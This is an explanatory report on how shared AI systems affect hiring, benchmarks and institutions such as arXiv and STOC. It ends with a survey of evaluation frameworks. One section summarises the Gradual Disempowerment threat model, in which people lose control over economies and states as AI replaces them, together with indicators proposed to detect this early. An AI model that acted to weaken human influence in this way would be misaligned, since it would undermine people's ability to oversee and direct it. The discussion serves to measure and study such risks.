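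Human experts can be as uniform as models. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than those of two models. But the models' shared failures were concentrated on dark skin, where they exceeded the rate expected if the models' errors were independent by about eight percentage points. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing the dermatologists with models could therefore reduce homogenisation overall while making it less equal across skin tones.

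### One supplier and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real hiring decisions. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all scored by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from people chosen at random from the pymetrics database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 got a "do not recommend" rating, which the researchers treat as a rejection because employers had too many applicants to review them all.

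Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would give a rough figure of 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses the rejection rate of each position people applied for, was also significantly below the observed figure. Of those who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

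Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application the person made in that time. Occasionally the link between companies was more direct, because 42 models were each used for positions at more than one company.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment were close to independent. After four applications, for instance, 28.9% of the invented applicants had no callback, against a prediction of 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening. However, Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants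 differ in ability, so employers with no supplier in common would still agree about some of them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they cannot say how much of the excess was error.

The researchers could, however, ask what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to models that had also scored people with overlapping applications. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

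The same data show that bias audits can miss disparities in individual positions when they pool a supplier's clients, as New York City's law allows. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of White applicants', a ratio of 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications.

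### Different suppliers with the same mistakes

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some of the models may have seen some answers in training.

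Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms hiring from the same applicants. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank them and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been independent. All the firms had the same job description, so some applicants were probably a poor fit for all of them.

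Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate agreement about merit from shared prejudice. Ten language models repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. If each model independently rejected half the candidates, about 1% would be excluded.

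The exclusion rate was 5.6% with base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Most of the increased agreement was unrelated to race, sex or age, and Bone and colleagues think it probably reflects better judgement of qualifications. Their evidence for that is limited, because measures of how well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained only 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. Much of the agreement could have other causes. Shared prejudice was clearest for age, with exclusion rates of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

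### Why a more accurate shared tool can make hiring worse

A tool can be better for each employer and still make their decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this with a model of two employers who each hire one person, in random order. An invented example with three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary, shows how this can happen.

| | Ranks the excellent candidate first | Second | Last |
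|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer's own recruiter | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Shared algorithm | 65% | 20% | 15% |

If both employers use the algorithm, they hire from the same ranking and miss the excellent candidate whenever it ranks her last, which is 15% of the time. If each relies on its own recruiter, the first employer misses her 40% of the time. When that happens, the second employer chooses between her and one ordinary candidate, and misses her 30% of the time. That 30% is the 20% of cases in which its recruiter ranks her last, plus half of the 20% in which the recruiter ranks her second. Both employers therefore miss her in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases, less often than with the algorithm, because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake.

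Each employer nevertheless does better by choosing the algorithm. If its rival uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises its chance of hiring her from 44% to 47.5%. If its rival already uses the algorithm, the algorithm still gives it a slightly better chance (42.5%) than a recruiter would (42.25%). So both adopt it, as they would if they relied on an accuracy test, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% they had when both used recruiters.

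The result depends on the numbers. If the algorithm ranked her last only 10% of the time, sharing it would be better than using the recruiters. The result also depends on the recruiters making independent mistakes, which the dermatologists' results give some reason to doubt.

### The case for shared systems

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use, though monoculture may change which ten. A high homogenisation ratio at the screening stage therefore doesn't prove that more people end up unemployed.

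This reply works best where the number of places is fixed. A welfare system has no such limit, so if every office uses the same faulty eligibility rule, the people it wrongly refuses do not free up payments for others. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that the same people need not lose out year after year, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. However, the game results stored at pymetrics did not reflect such changes, at least for 330 days.

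Shared systems have other advantages, such as treating like cases alike across organisations. They may also make discrimination easier to find and fix, since the results come from one ranking instead of the interaction of many. In the pymetrics study, for example, one supplier's records let researchers check 1,746 positions that they could hardly have examined employer by employer. In the hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found jobs got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model. The shared model also gave less of an advantage to people with the time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a single model, but multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random.

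Hedden and Raghavan concede that several independent judgements can contain more information than one. They propose combining many algorithms into a single score that everyone uses, but are unsure whether this is practical.

### Turning dependence into things an evaluator can record

A shared system also gives its supplier leverage over the organisations that use it. The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. If three suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of a market, the index is

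60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Market shares should be measured in decisions rather than contracts, since one contract may cover ten cases and another a million. The index also depends on how the evaluator defines the market. In WISeR, the Medicare pilot with one contractor in each of six states, equal shares would give a national index of about 1,667, but the index for patients in any one state is 10,000.

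The supplier concentration index doesn't measure outcome homogenisation, which is the extent to which the same people are rejected by different organisations. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from one company may reject different people, while models from different companies may reject the same people. The index can also understate dependence on a shared model. If three suppliers with a combined score of 4,600 all build on the same language model, the index for the underlying model would be 10,000. An evaluator should calculate the index for both suppliers and underlying models.

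| Question | What to record | What improvement would look like |
|---|---|---|
| What would switching take? | Rival quotes, months needed to move data and retrain staff | Cost and time fall from one contract to the next |
| Who can change a threshold? | Who proposed, approved and made each change, with dates | The organisation can test a change and make it without the supplier |
| Who holds the logs? | Whether the organisation can export every input, score and decision | An outside reviewer can rerun old cases |
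| Can staff work without the system? | Speed and errors on a random sample of cases with the system off | Staff finish the sample on time with no more errors than before |

Switching costs can be used to measure a supplier's leverage. Suppose the imaginary benefits office would spend £1.5 million on moving to an equally good tool, which it would use for five years. The current supplier can charge up to £300,000 a year more than its rival before the office would save money by switching. If keeping records in a format that any supplier can read cuts the cost of moving to £500,000, that maximum premium falls to £100,000 a year, which gives the office more bargaining power without changing the software's accuracy.

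The last row of the table matters most for institutional harm. An office can keep working after a contract fails if its staff can still examine claims without the tool, but replacing the tool will not bring those staff back once they have left.

By May 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies were using hiring algorithms from HireVue, whose shared audits appeared in New York. Each agency's procurement file covers its own contract, so every purchase could follow the rules while the government as a whole came to depend on one company. The researchers warn that a long outage could delay hiring at thousands of employers, including these agencies. HireVue's market share can't be worked out from the number of agencies using it, because an agency might use the software for a few posts or for all of them. To calculate the index, the government would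 need to count the applications each supplier screened.

Whoever controls the logs also controls what outsiders can find out. The pymetrics researchers worked under an agreement that left the company owning the data, let it end their access with 30 days' notice and required them to delete everything when the agreement expired. The company could demand the removal of confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings. These terms were generous for a private firm, and the researchers fear their results will discourage other firms from offering similar access. They suggest that legislators consider requiring suppliers to give researchers access.

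### Who controls the tests of AI itself

The same questions apply to the benchmarks that developers, buyers and governments use to compare AI models. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the company Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The two companies kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's results on the test. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Outsiders could not judge the score's independence without knowing who had paid for the test, though none of this proves that the score was wrong.

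Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic reason why good independent tests are scarce. As models improve, only the hardest questions distinguish between them, and few experts can write those. Suppose a new test would be worth a total of £10 million to the people who rely on it, but its maker could earn only £1 million. A private company would not spend £2 million on it, although the public would gain if it did. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, independent governance and a secret pool of questions with open procedures. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions but makes outsiders depend on whoever guards the pool, so the rules on access and publication matter as much as the questions.

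Shared errors can also make test scores misleading. Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that these judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as right. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

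An organisation can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. They count free computing credit as only partial control because the provider can withdraw it. Among 12 African evaluation projects, no project that controlled the design but not the resources was more than partly independent. The study is small and relies on published documents, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

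Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and the published records do not mention Kenya running any models. This was still a larger role than in earlier work, where Kenya had only annotated data. A record of who designed, ran and could repeat each test would show both this progress and the remaining dependence, which a list of participating countries would miss.

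## Measuring pressure on courts, universities and other public institutions

Some pressures on public institutions have no single source that an investigator could trace. If 20,000 researchers each use AI to write one extra paper a year, none of them has done anything wrong, yet reviewers have 20,000 more papers to check. An audit of one tool or one university would miss the problem, so evaluators need figures for the whole institution, in this case peer review.

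### Load, capacity, range and rules

| Indicator | What it measures | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Work arriving | Submissions, court filings, backlogs | More work can mean that more people have access |
| Capacity | Means of doing the work | Trained staff, skills, reviewers' hours | A headcount says little about skill |
| Range | Variety in what people produce or hear | Topics, sources, viewpoints | Variety can grow because nonsense gets in |
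| Rule change | Who may take part, and on what terms | Caps, fees, evidence requirements | The same rule can repair one thing and damage another |

Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings a month and has 1,000 staff hours to deal with them. AI then helps more people to file, and the number rises to 1,200. The backlog follows from load and capacity:

backlog next month = backlog this month + filings received − filings completed

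Suppose a court with no backlog starts receiving 1,200 filings a month but has time to decide only 1,000 at an hour each. The backlog grows by 200 a month, so after a year 2,400 cases are waiting. The court could stop the growth by spending 50 minutes on each filing, but the size of the backlog wouldn't show that every case was getting a sixth less attention. An evaluator should therefore record the time spent per case and have experts redo a sample of decisions.

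The extra filings may also reflect an improvement. If they come from tenants with valid claims who could never afford a lawyer, the court is serving its purpose better than before, even if the queue is longer.

### A consultation with 18 million fake comments

Counting public comments can mislead about who is taking part. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York Attorney General's investigation, published in 2021, found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million of these, and a 19-year-old student who supported the rules submitted another 7.7 million using software and invented names.

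Using the 22 million comments as a measure of public interest would have overstated it by a factor of about five. Evaluators of a consultation also need to know, at a minimum, how many commenters are real people who agreed to comment and how many different arguments they made. The case is a useful baseline because it happened years before language models could write a different letter for each invented person. Finding fake comments in a consultation today would therefore not prove that generative AI had caused the problem.

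### Submissions to arXiv

Scientific publishing has better records than most institutions. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check submissions. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

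Submissions to arXiv doubled in the last two years, but they were already growing, steadily over three decades according to Physics Today. Growth averaged about 9.6% a year between the 2016 and 2024 figures. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, some 15,600 fewer than it did. That excess is a rough estimate from single months, but it measures the new pressure better than the doubling does.

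Boboris says AI tools are contributing to the increase by speeding up parts of research. The growth is uneven. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in the two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response. More people now study AI, so part of that rise may be unrelated to writing tools.

There is less evidence on capacity. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. To find out whether papers have become harder to handle, an evaluator would need the same ratio for earlier years and the hours moderators worked.

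### The October cap

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. According to Avasthi, submitters may also have only three active submissions at a time, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few who went well beyond it. AI has removed that limit, so arXiv adopted the cap as a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures.

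Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 1,789 more than in September. This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because October's total might have been even higher without it. The cap applied to every submitter and every subject on the same day, so there was no group for comparison. Kentucky created the same difficulty when all its judges began using a new risk score at the same time.

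There is another reason not to expect a sharp fall. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Three co-authors can post six papers a month between them.

Another institution's rules may also have pushed the count up. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science with a 2 November deadline, required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before submitting it to the conference. Its public list of submissions later included 1,665 papers, nearly as many as the whole rise at arXiv. Many of these would have gone to arXiv anyway, and some arrived before October or in the last two days before the deadline. The rule therefore explains only part of the increase, but one institution's response to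 AI can still add to another's load.

### What STOC is trying to protect

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Before the deadline, STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. The 1,665 papers on the list work out to about 17 per member of the 99-person programme committee. With 800 submissions, a committee of that size would have had about eight per member. Outside reviewers share the work, so this ratio isn't the number of papers each member reads, but it measures load relative to capacity better than a submission count does.

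STOC's organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them, and this is their main worry. Such a paper can be correct and important, and would pass any test of accuracy, but its author could not answer questions about it. This matters because STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

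The committee debated the problem and voted for a set of rules that it calls experiments. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. For 1,665 papers, that is 555 to 833 hours.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that reviewers need not watch the videos, but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. This is a large change in what the conference judges, and seems at odds with its assurance that the paper is still the main thing it evaluates. The rule may identify authors who don't understand their own proofs, but it may also penalise people who understand their work but speak badly or in a second language.

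It is too early to say whether the rules limited submissions. STOC's total roughly doubled, while submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. STOC's deadline came later, when authors may have had better AI tools, so its larger increase does not show that the rules attracted papers. Some listed papers may also have dropped out, since STOC treated any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn.

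### When a new rule is damage and when it is repair

A new rule, such as arXiv's cap on submissions, is evidence that an institution is adapting. Boboris sees the cap as a way to give volunteers time to moderate fairly. Avasthi argues that it now makes moderators' available time determine how much science enters the record, when AI could let researchers get from a question to a result in days. Both descriptions fit, because the cap protects arXiv's capacity by restricting what it accepts.

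Institutions under similar pressure can respond in opposite ways. In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned text generated by language models. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility. The number of restrictions would therefore be a poor measure of how much pressure AI puts on a field.

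A dated list of rules at least shows what an institution has been giving up. Before it introduced the cap, arXiv restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder reports that these had never officially been accepted types of paper, but that moderators used to let them in at their discretion. The restriction reduced that discretion. In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated errors they clearly haven't checked, which gave moderators something new to investigate. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

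Evaluators could check three things to judge whether the October cap fixes the problem. The first is whether moderators now spend longer on each paper and catch more bad ones. The second is how much good work the cap delays, which arXiv could estimate by inviting capped authors to register the papers they are holding back and having experts read a random sample. The third is which researchers the cap restricts most. A researcher working alone can post 24 papers a year, while ten colleagues who take turns submitting can post 240. If the papers held back come mainly from people without co-authors, the cap has made access less equal, even if it has made moderation fairer.

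### Whether AI narrows science

Submission counts also don't show what the papers are about. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise research that used AI, from older machine learning to recent generative models, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Checked against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that did use AI with the share of AI-using papers that the model flagged.

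Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a narrower range of subjects. When each paper was represented as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, the spread of the points was 4.63% smaller for research that used AI. Scientists doing follow-up work also engaged with one another 22% less.

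The career figures don't measure what AI does for a given scientist, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. The figure for range compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't measure whether the literature as a whole has narrowed. AI papers could cover a narrower range and still add to the literature without displacing other work.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a field publishes 25 papers a year on each of four topics. The effective number of topics is one divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, with shares written as fractions:

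1 / (0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 4

AI then makes it easy to write 100 more papers on the first topic, which has the most data. That topic's share rises to 62.5%, the other three fall to 12.5% each, and the effective number of topics falls to 2.3. The other three topics still have 25 papers each. Whether science has lost anything depends on whether those topics lose attention and money. If researchers abandon a topic with little data, the loss is real. An evaluator should therefore report the number of papers and researchers on each topic, along with a measure of concentration.

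### Can AI damage an institution by working as intended?

Hartzog and Silbey make three charges against AI, based on its affordances, the properties of a thing that encourage some uses and discourage others. First, they argue, AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, so they lose the skill. STOC authors who cannot explain their own theorems would be an example. Second, AI encourages organisations to automate choices, which removes the moments when someone might object, and institutions need objections in order to change course. Third, people who turn to software instead of colleagues lose the relationships through which an institution passes on knowledge and a sense of purpose.

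AI can damage institutions without being misused. In Hendrix's summary of Hartzog and Silbey's view, AI usually does this damage while "working exactly as intended" (*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, 2026). In a podcast, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed how AI undermines expertise through both accuracy and inaccuracy. Staff have less reason to practise their skills if a tool is accurate, and have to repair its mistakes if it isn't. This is plausible, but if both accuracy and inaccuracy do harm, no accuracy figure could count against the theory, so testing it requires other evidence.

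Hartzog and Silbey consider a more hopeful proposal, in which agencies keep clear lines of human accountability, let staff verify that a system works, and use AI only where it does not weaken their legitimacy. They reply that these safeguards rarely survive when people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly. New York's hiring law somewhat supports their view, but Amsterdam's decision to abandon its welfare model is a counterexample.

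Perlman's objection that they compare AI with ideal institutions also applies to their predictions. In the abstract that Indisputably reprints, he argues that they overstate some risks and overlook ways AI could help institutions that already work badly. They concede that institutions have been fragile for some time, and add in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. The dispute is therefore about what AI adds to an existing decline, which suggests observations that could favour one side or the other.

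| What to observe | Would favour Hartzog and Silbey | Would favour Perlman |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working with the AI switched off | Skills fall most where staff rely on it most, even if it is accurate | Skills hold steady, or novices learn faster |
| What happens to objections | Fewer complaints or dissents lead to a new rule | Staff find errors sooner and change rules faster |
| Time with colleagues | Senior staff spend less time training juniors | Time saved on paperwork goes into training |
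| People who previously had no help | They get wrong answers and give up | More of them pursue valid claims and win |

Each comparison should start before AI is introduced and include similar organisations that use less of it. In his review for Jotwell, Horwitz suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. If so, organisations should decline faster where AI use has grown faster, after adjusting for how fast each was declining before.

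STOC provides evidence for both sides. Its organisers describe a loss of understanding that results from AI doing its job well. But they also noticed the loss, debated it, voted on a response and published their reasons, which is hard to reconcile with a "death sentence". However, they learned their field before AI could do much of it, so a better test will come when researchers trained with AI have to make such decisions.

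Evidence may not settle the argument, because the two sides also differ on how much proof they need. Horwitz reads Perlman as weighing harms against benefits, and suggests that Hartzog and Silbey's position resembles the precautionary principle, under which a threat of irreversible catastrophe justifies acting before there is proof. Someone who takes the precautionary view could accept every figure that has so far favoured Perlman and still want to restrict AI.

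### The indicators proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could irreversibly lose influence over economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them productive. If AI replaces people in these roles, each system loses a reason to serve them, even if no AI seizes power and every AI follows its instructions.

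Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to detect this early:

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income, AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, AI's ability to persuade |
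| Politics | The complexity of legislation, AI's role in law, policy and security, how far voting and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

They also want to track effects that cross between systems, such as AI's use in lobbying, and call for similar measures in research and education. They acknowledge that many of these systems lack an external reference point. A few indicators have historical baselines. Labour's share of American GDP has been around 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70%. Most of the others have no baseline, so data collection would have to start now.

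A history alone does not make an indicator valid. It must also rise and fall with the thing it stands for, here people's influence.

### Does complex law mean incomprehensible law?

Kulveit and colleagues propose using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. It is reasonable to worry that people can't, because citizens who need AI to understand the law depend on whoever supplies the AI. Complexity is also easy to compute from the length of a law, the length of its sentences and the number of cross-references.

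But a law's simplicity score can move the wrong way. A hardship clause would have made the Dutch childcare benefit law longer, but it might have saved families from having to repay everything over a small mistake. A one-sentence law that let an agency decide claims "by any system it considers suitable" would score as very simple, although nobody could use it to predict a decision.

A direct test would be more expensive but more informative. Evaluators could give a random sample of people several made-up cases, ask how the law would decide each one, and compare their answers with those of judges. Half of the sample would have AI help. Suppose people working alone get 60% of cases right under an old law and 40% under its replacement, while people with AI help get 65% and 85%. People with help understand the new law better than the old one, but the gap between the two groups, which measures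 dependence on AI, has grown from 5 points to 45. The complexity score would not detect the improvement or the size of the dependence.

### Does labour's share of income measure human influence?

Labour's share of income is well measured but ambiguous. Suppose an economy produces £100 billion, of which workers receive £60 billion. If AI doubles output and total wages rise to £80 billion, labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, although workers earn a third more. Kulveit and colleagues call this pattern relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy.

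The figures are also consistent with a more familiar shift of power, from workers to shareholders rather than from people to machines. The other £120 billion goes to the people who own companies, and they may still decide how to spend it. Labour's share could also stay at 60% while consumers let AI agents do all their shopping. People's control over demand would then fall without any change in the indicator.

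Counting AI's share separately, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, would help to distinguish these cases, but there may be no single way to calculate it. Suppose a worker produces £100 of work a day with AI and £60 without it, and the AI produces nothing useful alone. Removing the AI would reduce output by £40, and removing the worker would reduce it by £100. These reductions add up to £140, more than the total output. Statisticians would have to choose a convention for dividing the £100, and AI's reported share would depend on their choice. The share of large spending decisions that a person reviewed would measure control more directly, provided the review involved more than a signature.

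### A model with borrowed erosion rates

Where measurements are missing, modellers may borrow numbers from elsewhere. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations, *C*. If *D* is the share of decisions it delegates to AI, and *U* is 1 in a year when staff don't use their skills and 0 otherwise, then

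*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − δ*D* − α*U*)

Sahoo sets the erosion from delegation (δ) at 8% a year and the erosion from disuse (α) at 9%. In the model's baseline, institutions pass a point of no return after 18 years, plus or minus three.

The two rates are poorly supported. For disuse, Sahoo cites monthly skill losses of 5–15% and 10–20%, and "scales" them to 8–12% a year. But a loss of 5% a month compounds to 46% a year, and 20% a month to 93%. Elsewhere in the paper, Sahoo puts the annual equivalent of the higher range at 60–95%, then describes 9% as conservative. One source for these losses is a psychology article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd basis for estimating how quickly officials lose governing skills. Other figures are losses per task or per change of role, which cannot be converted to annual rates without an estimate of how often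 the tasks or changes occur.

The margin of three years is misleading too, since Sahoo's tests with other rates give 8 to 50 years. The result also depends on where the point of no return lies. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year under the baseline rates, so it halves in under four years but takes more than 12 to fall to a tenth of its starting level.

Sahoo reports that an irreversible threshold appears whichever rates the model uses, and treats this as a sign of robustness. However, the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay the same, and changing the rates cannot test that assumption.

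The historical check also includes percentages that cannot be right as published. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to 52%. Those percentages imply a total federal budget of about $175 billion, but the actual budget was in the trillions. They may be shares of a smaller total.

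Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that one country's budget is limited evidence. Some of the paper's proposed measurements are more useful than its forecast, including how long policy experts stay in prevention posts and how often people challenge AI recommendations, although the frequency of challenges is as ambiguous as a low override rate. It would be better to leave δ and α blank until institutions have measured them, for instance by testing staff every year with the AI switched off.

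### Attribution and missing baselines

Even good annual measurements would not show what caused a change. The number of papers could rise because of AI tools, more scientists, or employers who reward long publication lists. Court filings could rise after a recession. A difference-in-differences study could compare places where AI spread quickly with places where it spread slowly, but institutions share people. If computer scientists who review for several conferences spend more time on AI-written submissions to one of them, they have less time for the others. A conference with little AI use would then decline too, seemingly for unrelated reasons, and the comparison would understate AI's effect.

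Evaluators can reduce this problem by tracking people as well as organisations. A conference could ask reviewers how many papers they reviewed elsewhere that year, and a court could record how many of its judges also cover other courts.

Missing historical data is harder to replace. arXiv can count submissions back to 1991, but those counts don't measure how carefully anyone read the papers. After its 2027 edition, STOC could use the videos it requires from authors to calculate the share who could not explain their work. It has no comparable figure for 2020, when it didn't require videos, though some authors surely explained their work badly then too. Where recordings of old conference talks survive, reviewers could score them alongside new recordings, without knowing which results involved AI. That would give STOC a partial baseline, limited to accepted papers.

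## How evaluation frameworks have tried to include institutional effects

Organisations often lack a baseline, as STOC does, because nobody had a reason to record one. Evaluation frameworks are meant to give them a reason by setting out what evaluators should examine, and some governments have made evaluation compulsory. The frameworks differ in what triggers an evaluation, what evaluators examine, what evidence counts, whether evaluation continues once the system is in use, and what happens after a bad result. Researchers have concentrated on what to examine and left the rest to governments.

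### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers by how much context they consider. A capability evaluation tests the model or its parts, such as its training data. A human interaction evaluation studies people using the system. A systemic impact evaluation examines the structures around the system, from the care in one hospital to a labour market.

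Suppose the imaginary benefits office has a language model write the letters that tell people why their payments have stopped. In a capability evaluation, staff check 1,000 letters and find that 980 give the right reason and deadline. In a human interaction evaluation, they show the letters to claimants and find that only half can say what evidence to send. In a systemic evaluation, they work out what share of wrongly stopped payments the office now corrects on appeal. Even though 98% of the letters are right, that share may fall if they replaced a telephone line, or rise if they replaced letters that nobody could understand.

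In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) suggest dividing evaluation among three groups. Developers are well placed to test a model's capabilities, the companies and authorities that apply it can study how people use it, and wider public bodies can assess its effects on society. This division is sensible, but it leaves systemic evaluation to bodies that rarely control the logs and data they would need.

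The team also counted the evaluations of generative AI it knew of up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6% tested capabilities, 9.1% studied human interaction and 5.3% examined systemic impact. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found the same imbalance.

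These percentages count every evaluation equally, although one study of a labour market can take more effort than a dozen benchmarks. They also cover only generative AI, so they leave out bail trials, benefit audits and welfare inquiries. They show what evaluations in this young field had neglected by the end of 2023, when many generative AI systems had been in use for about a year.

Part of the neglect comes from convenience. Researchers designed two tests, Winogender and Winobias, to check whether software can work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers reused them to measure social bias, because the results show whether a model associates jobs with men or women. Other researchers built similar tests for images. Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity that Rauh and colleagues found, 23% measured this one link between gender and occupation. They argue that evaluators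 could consider more context by borrowing existing methods from economics, ethnography and long-term studies of behaviour.

### Naming effects on society

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) makes a simpler distinction, between a base system that has no particular use yet and that system's effects on people and society. It lists seven things to evaluate in the base system, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The effects on people and society fall into five broad areas, one of which is the concentration of authority.

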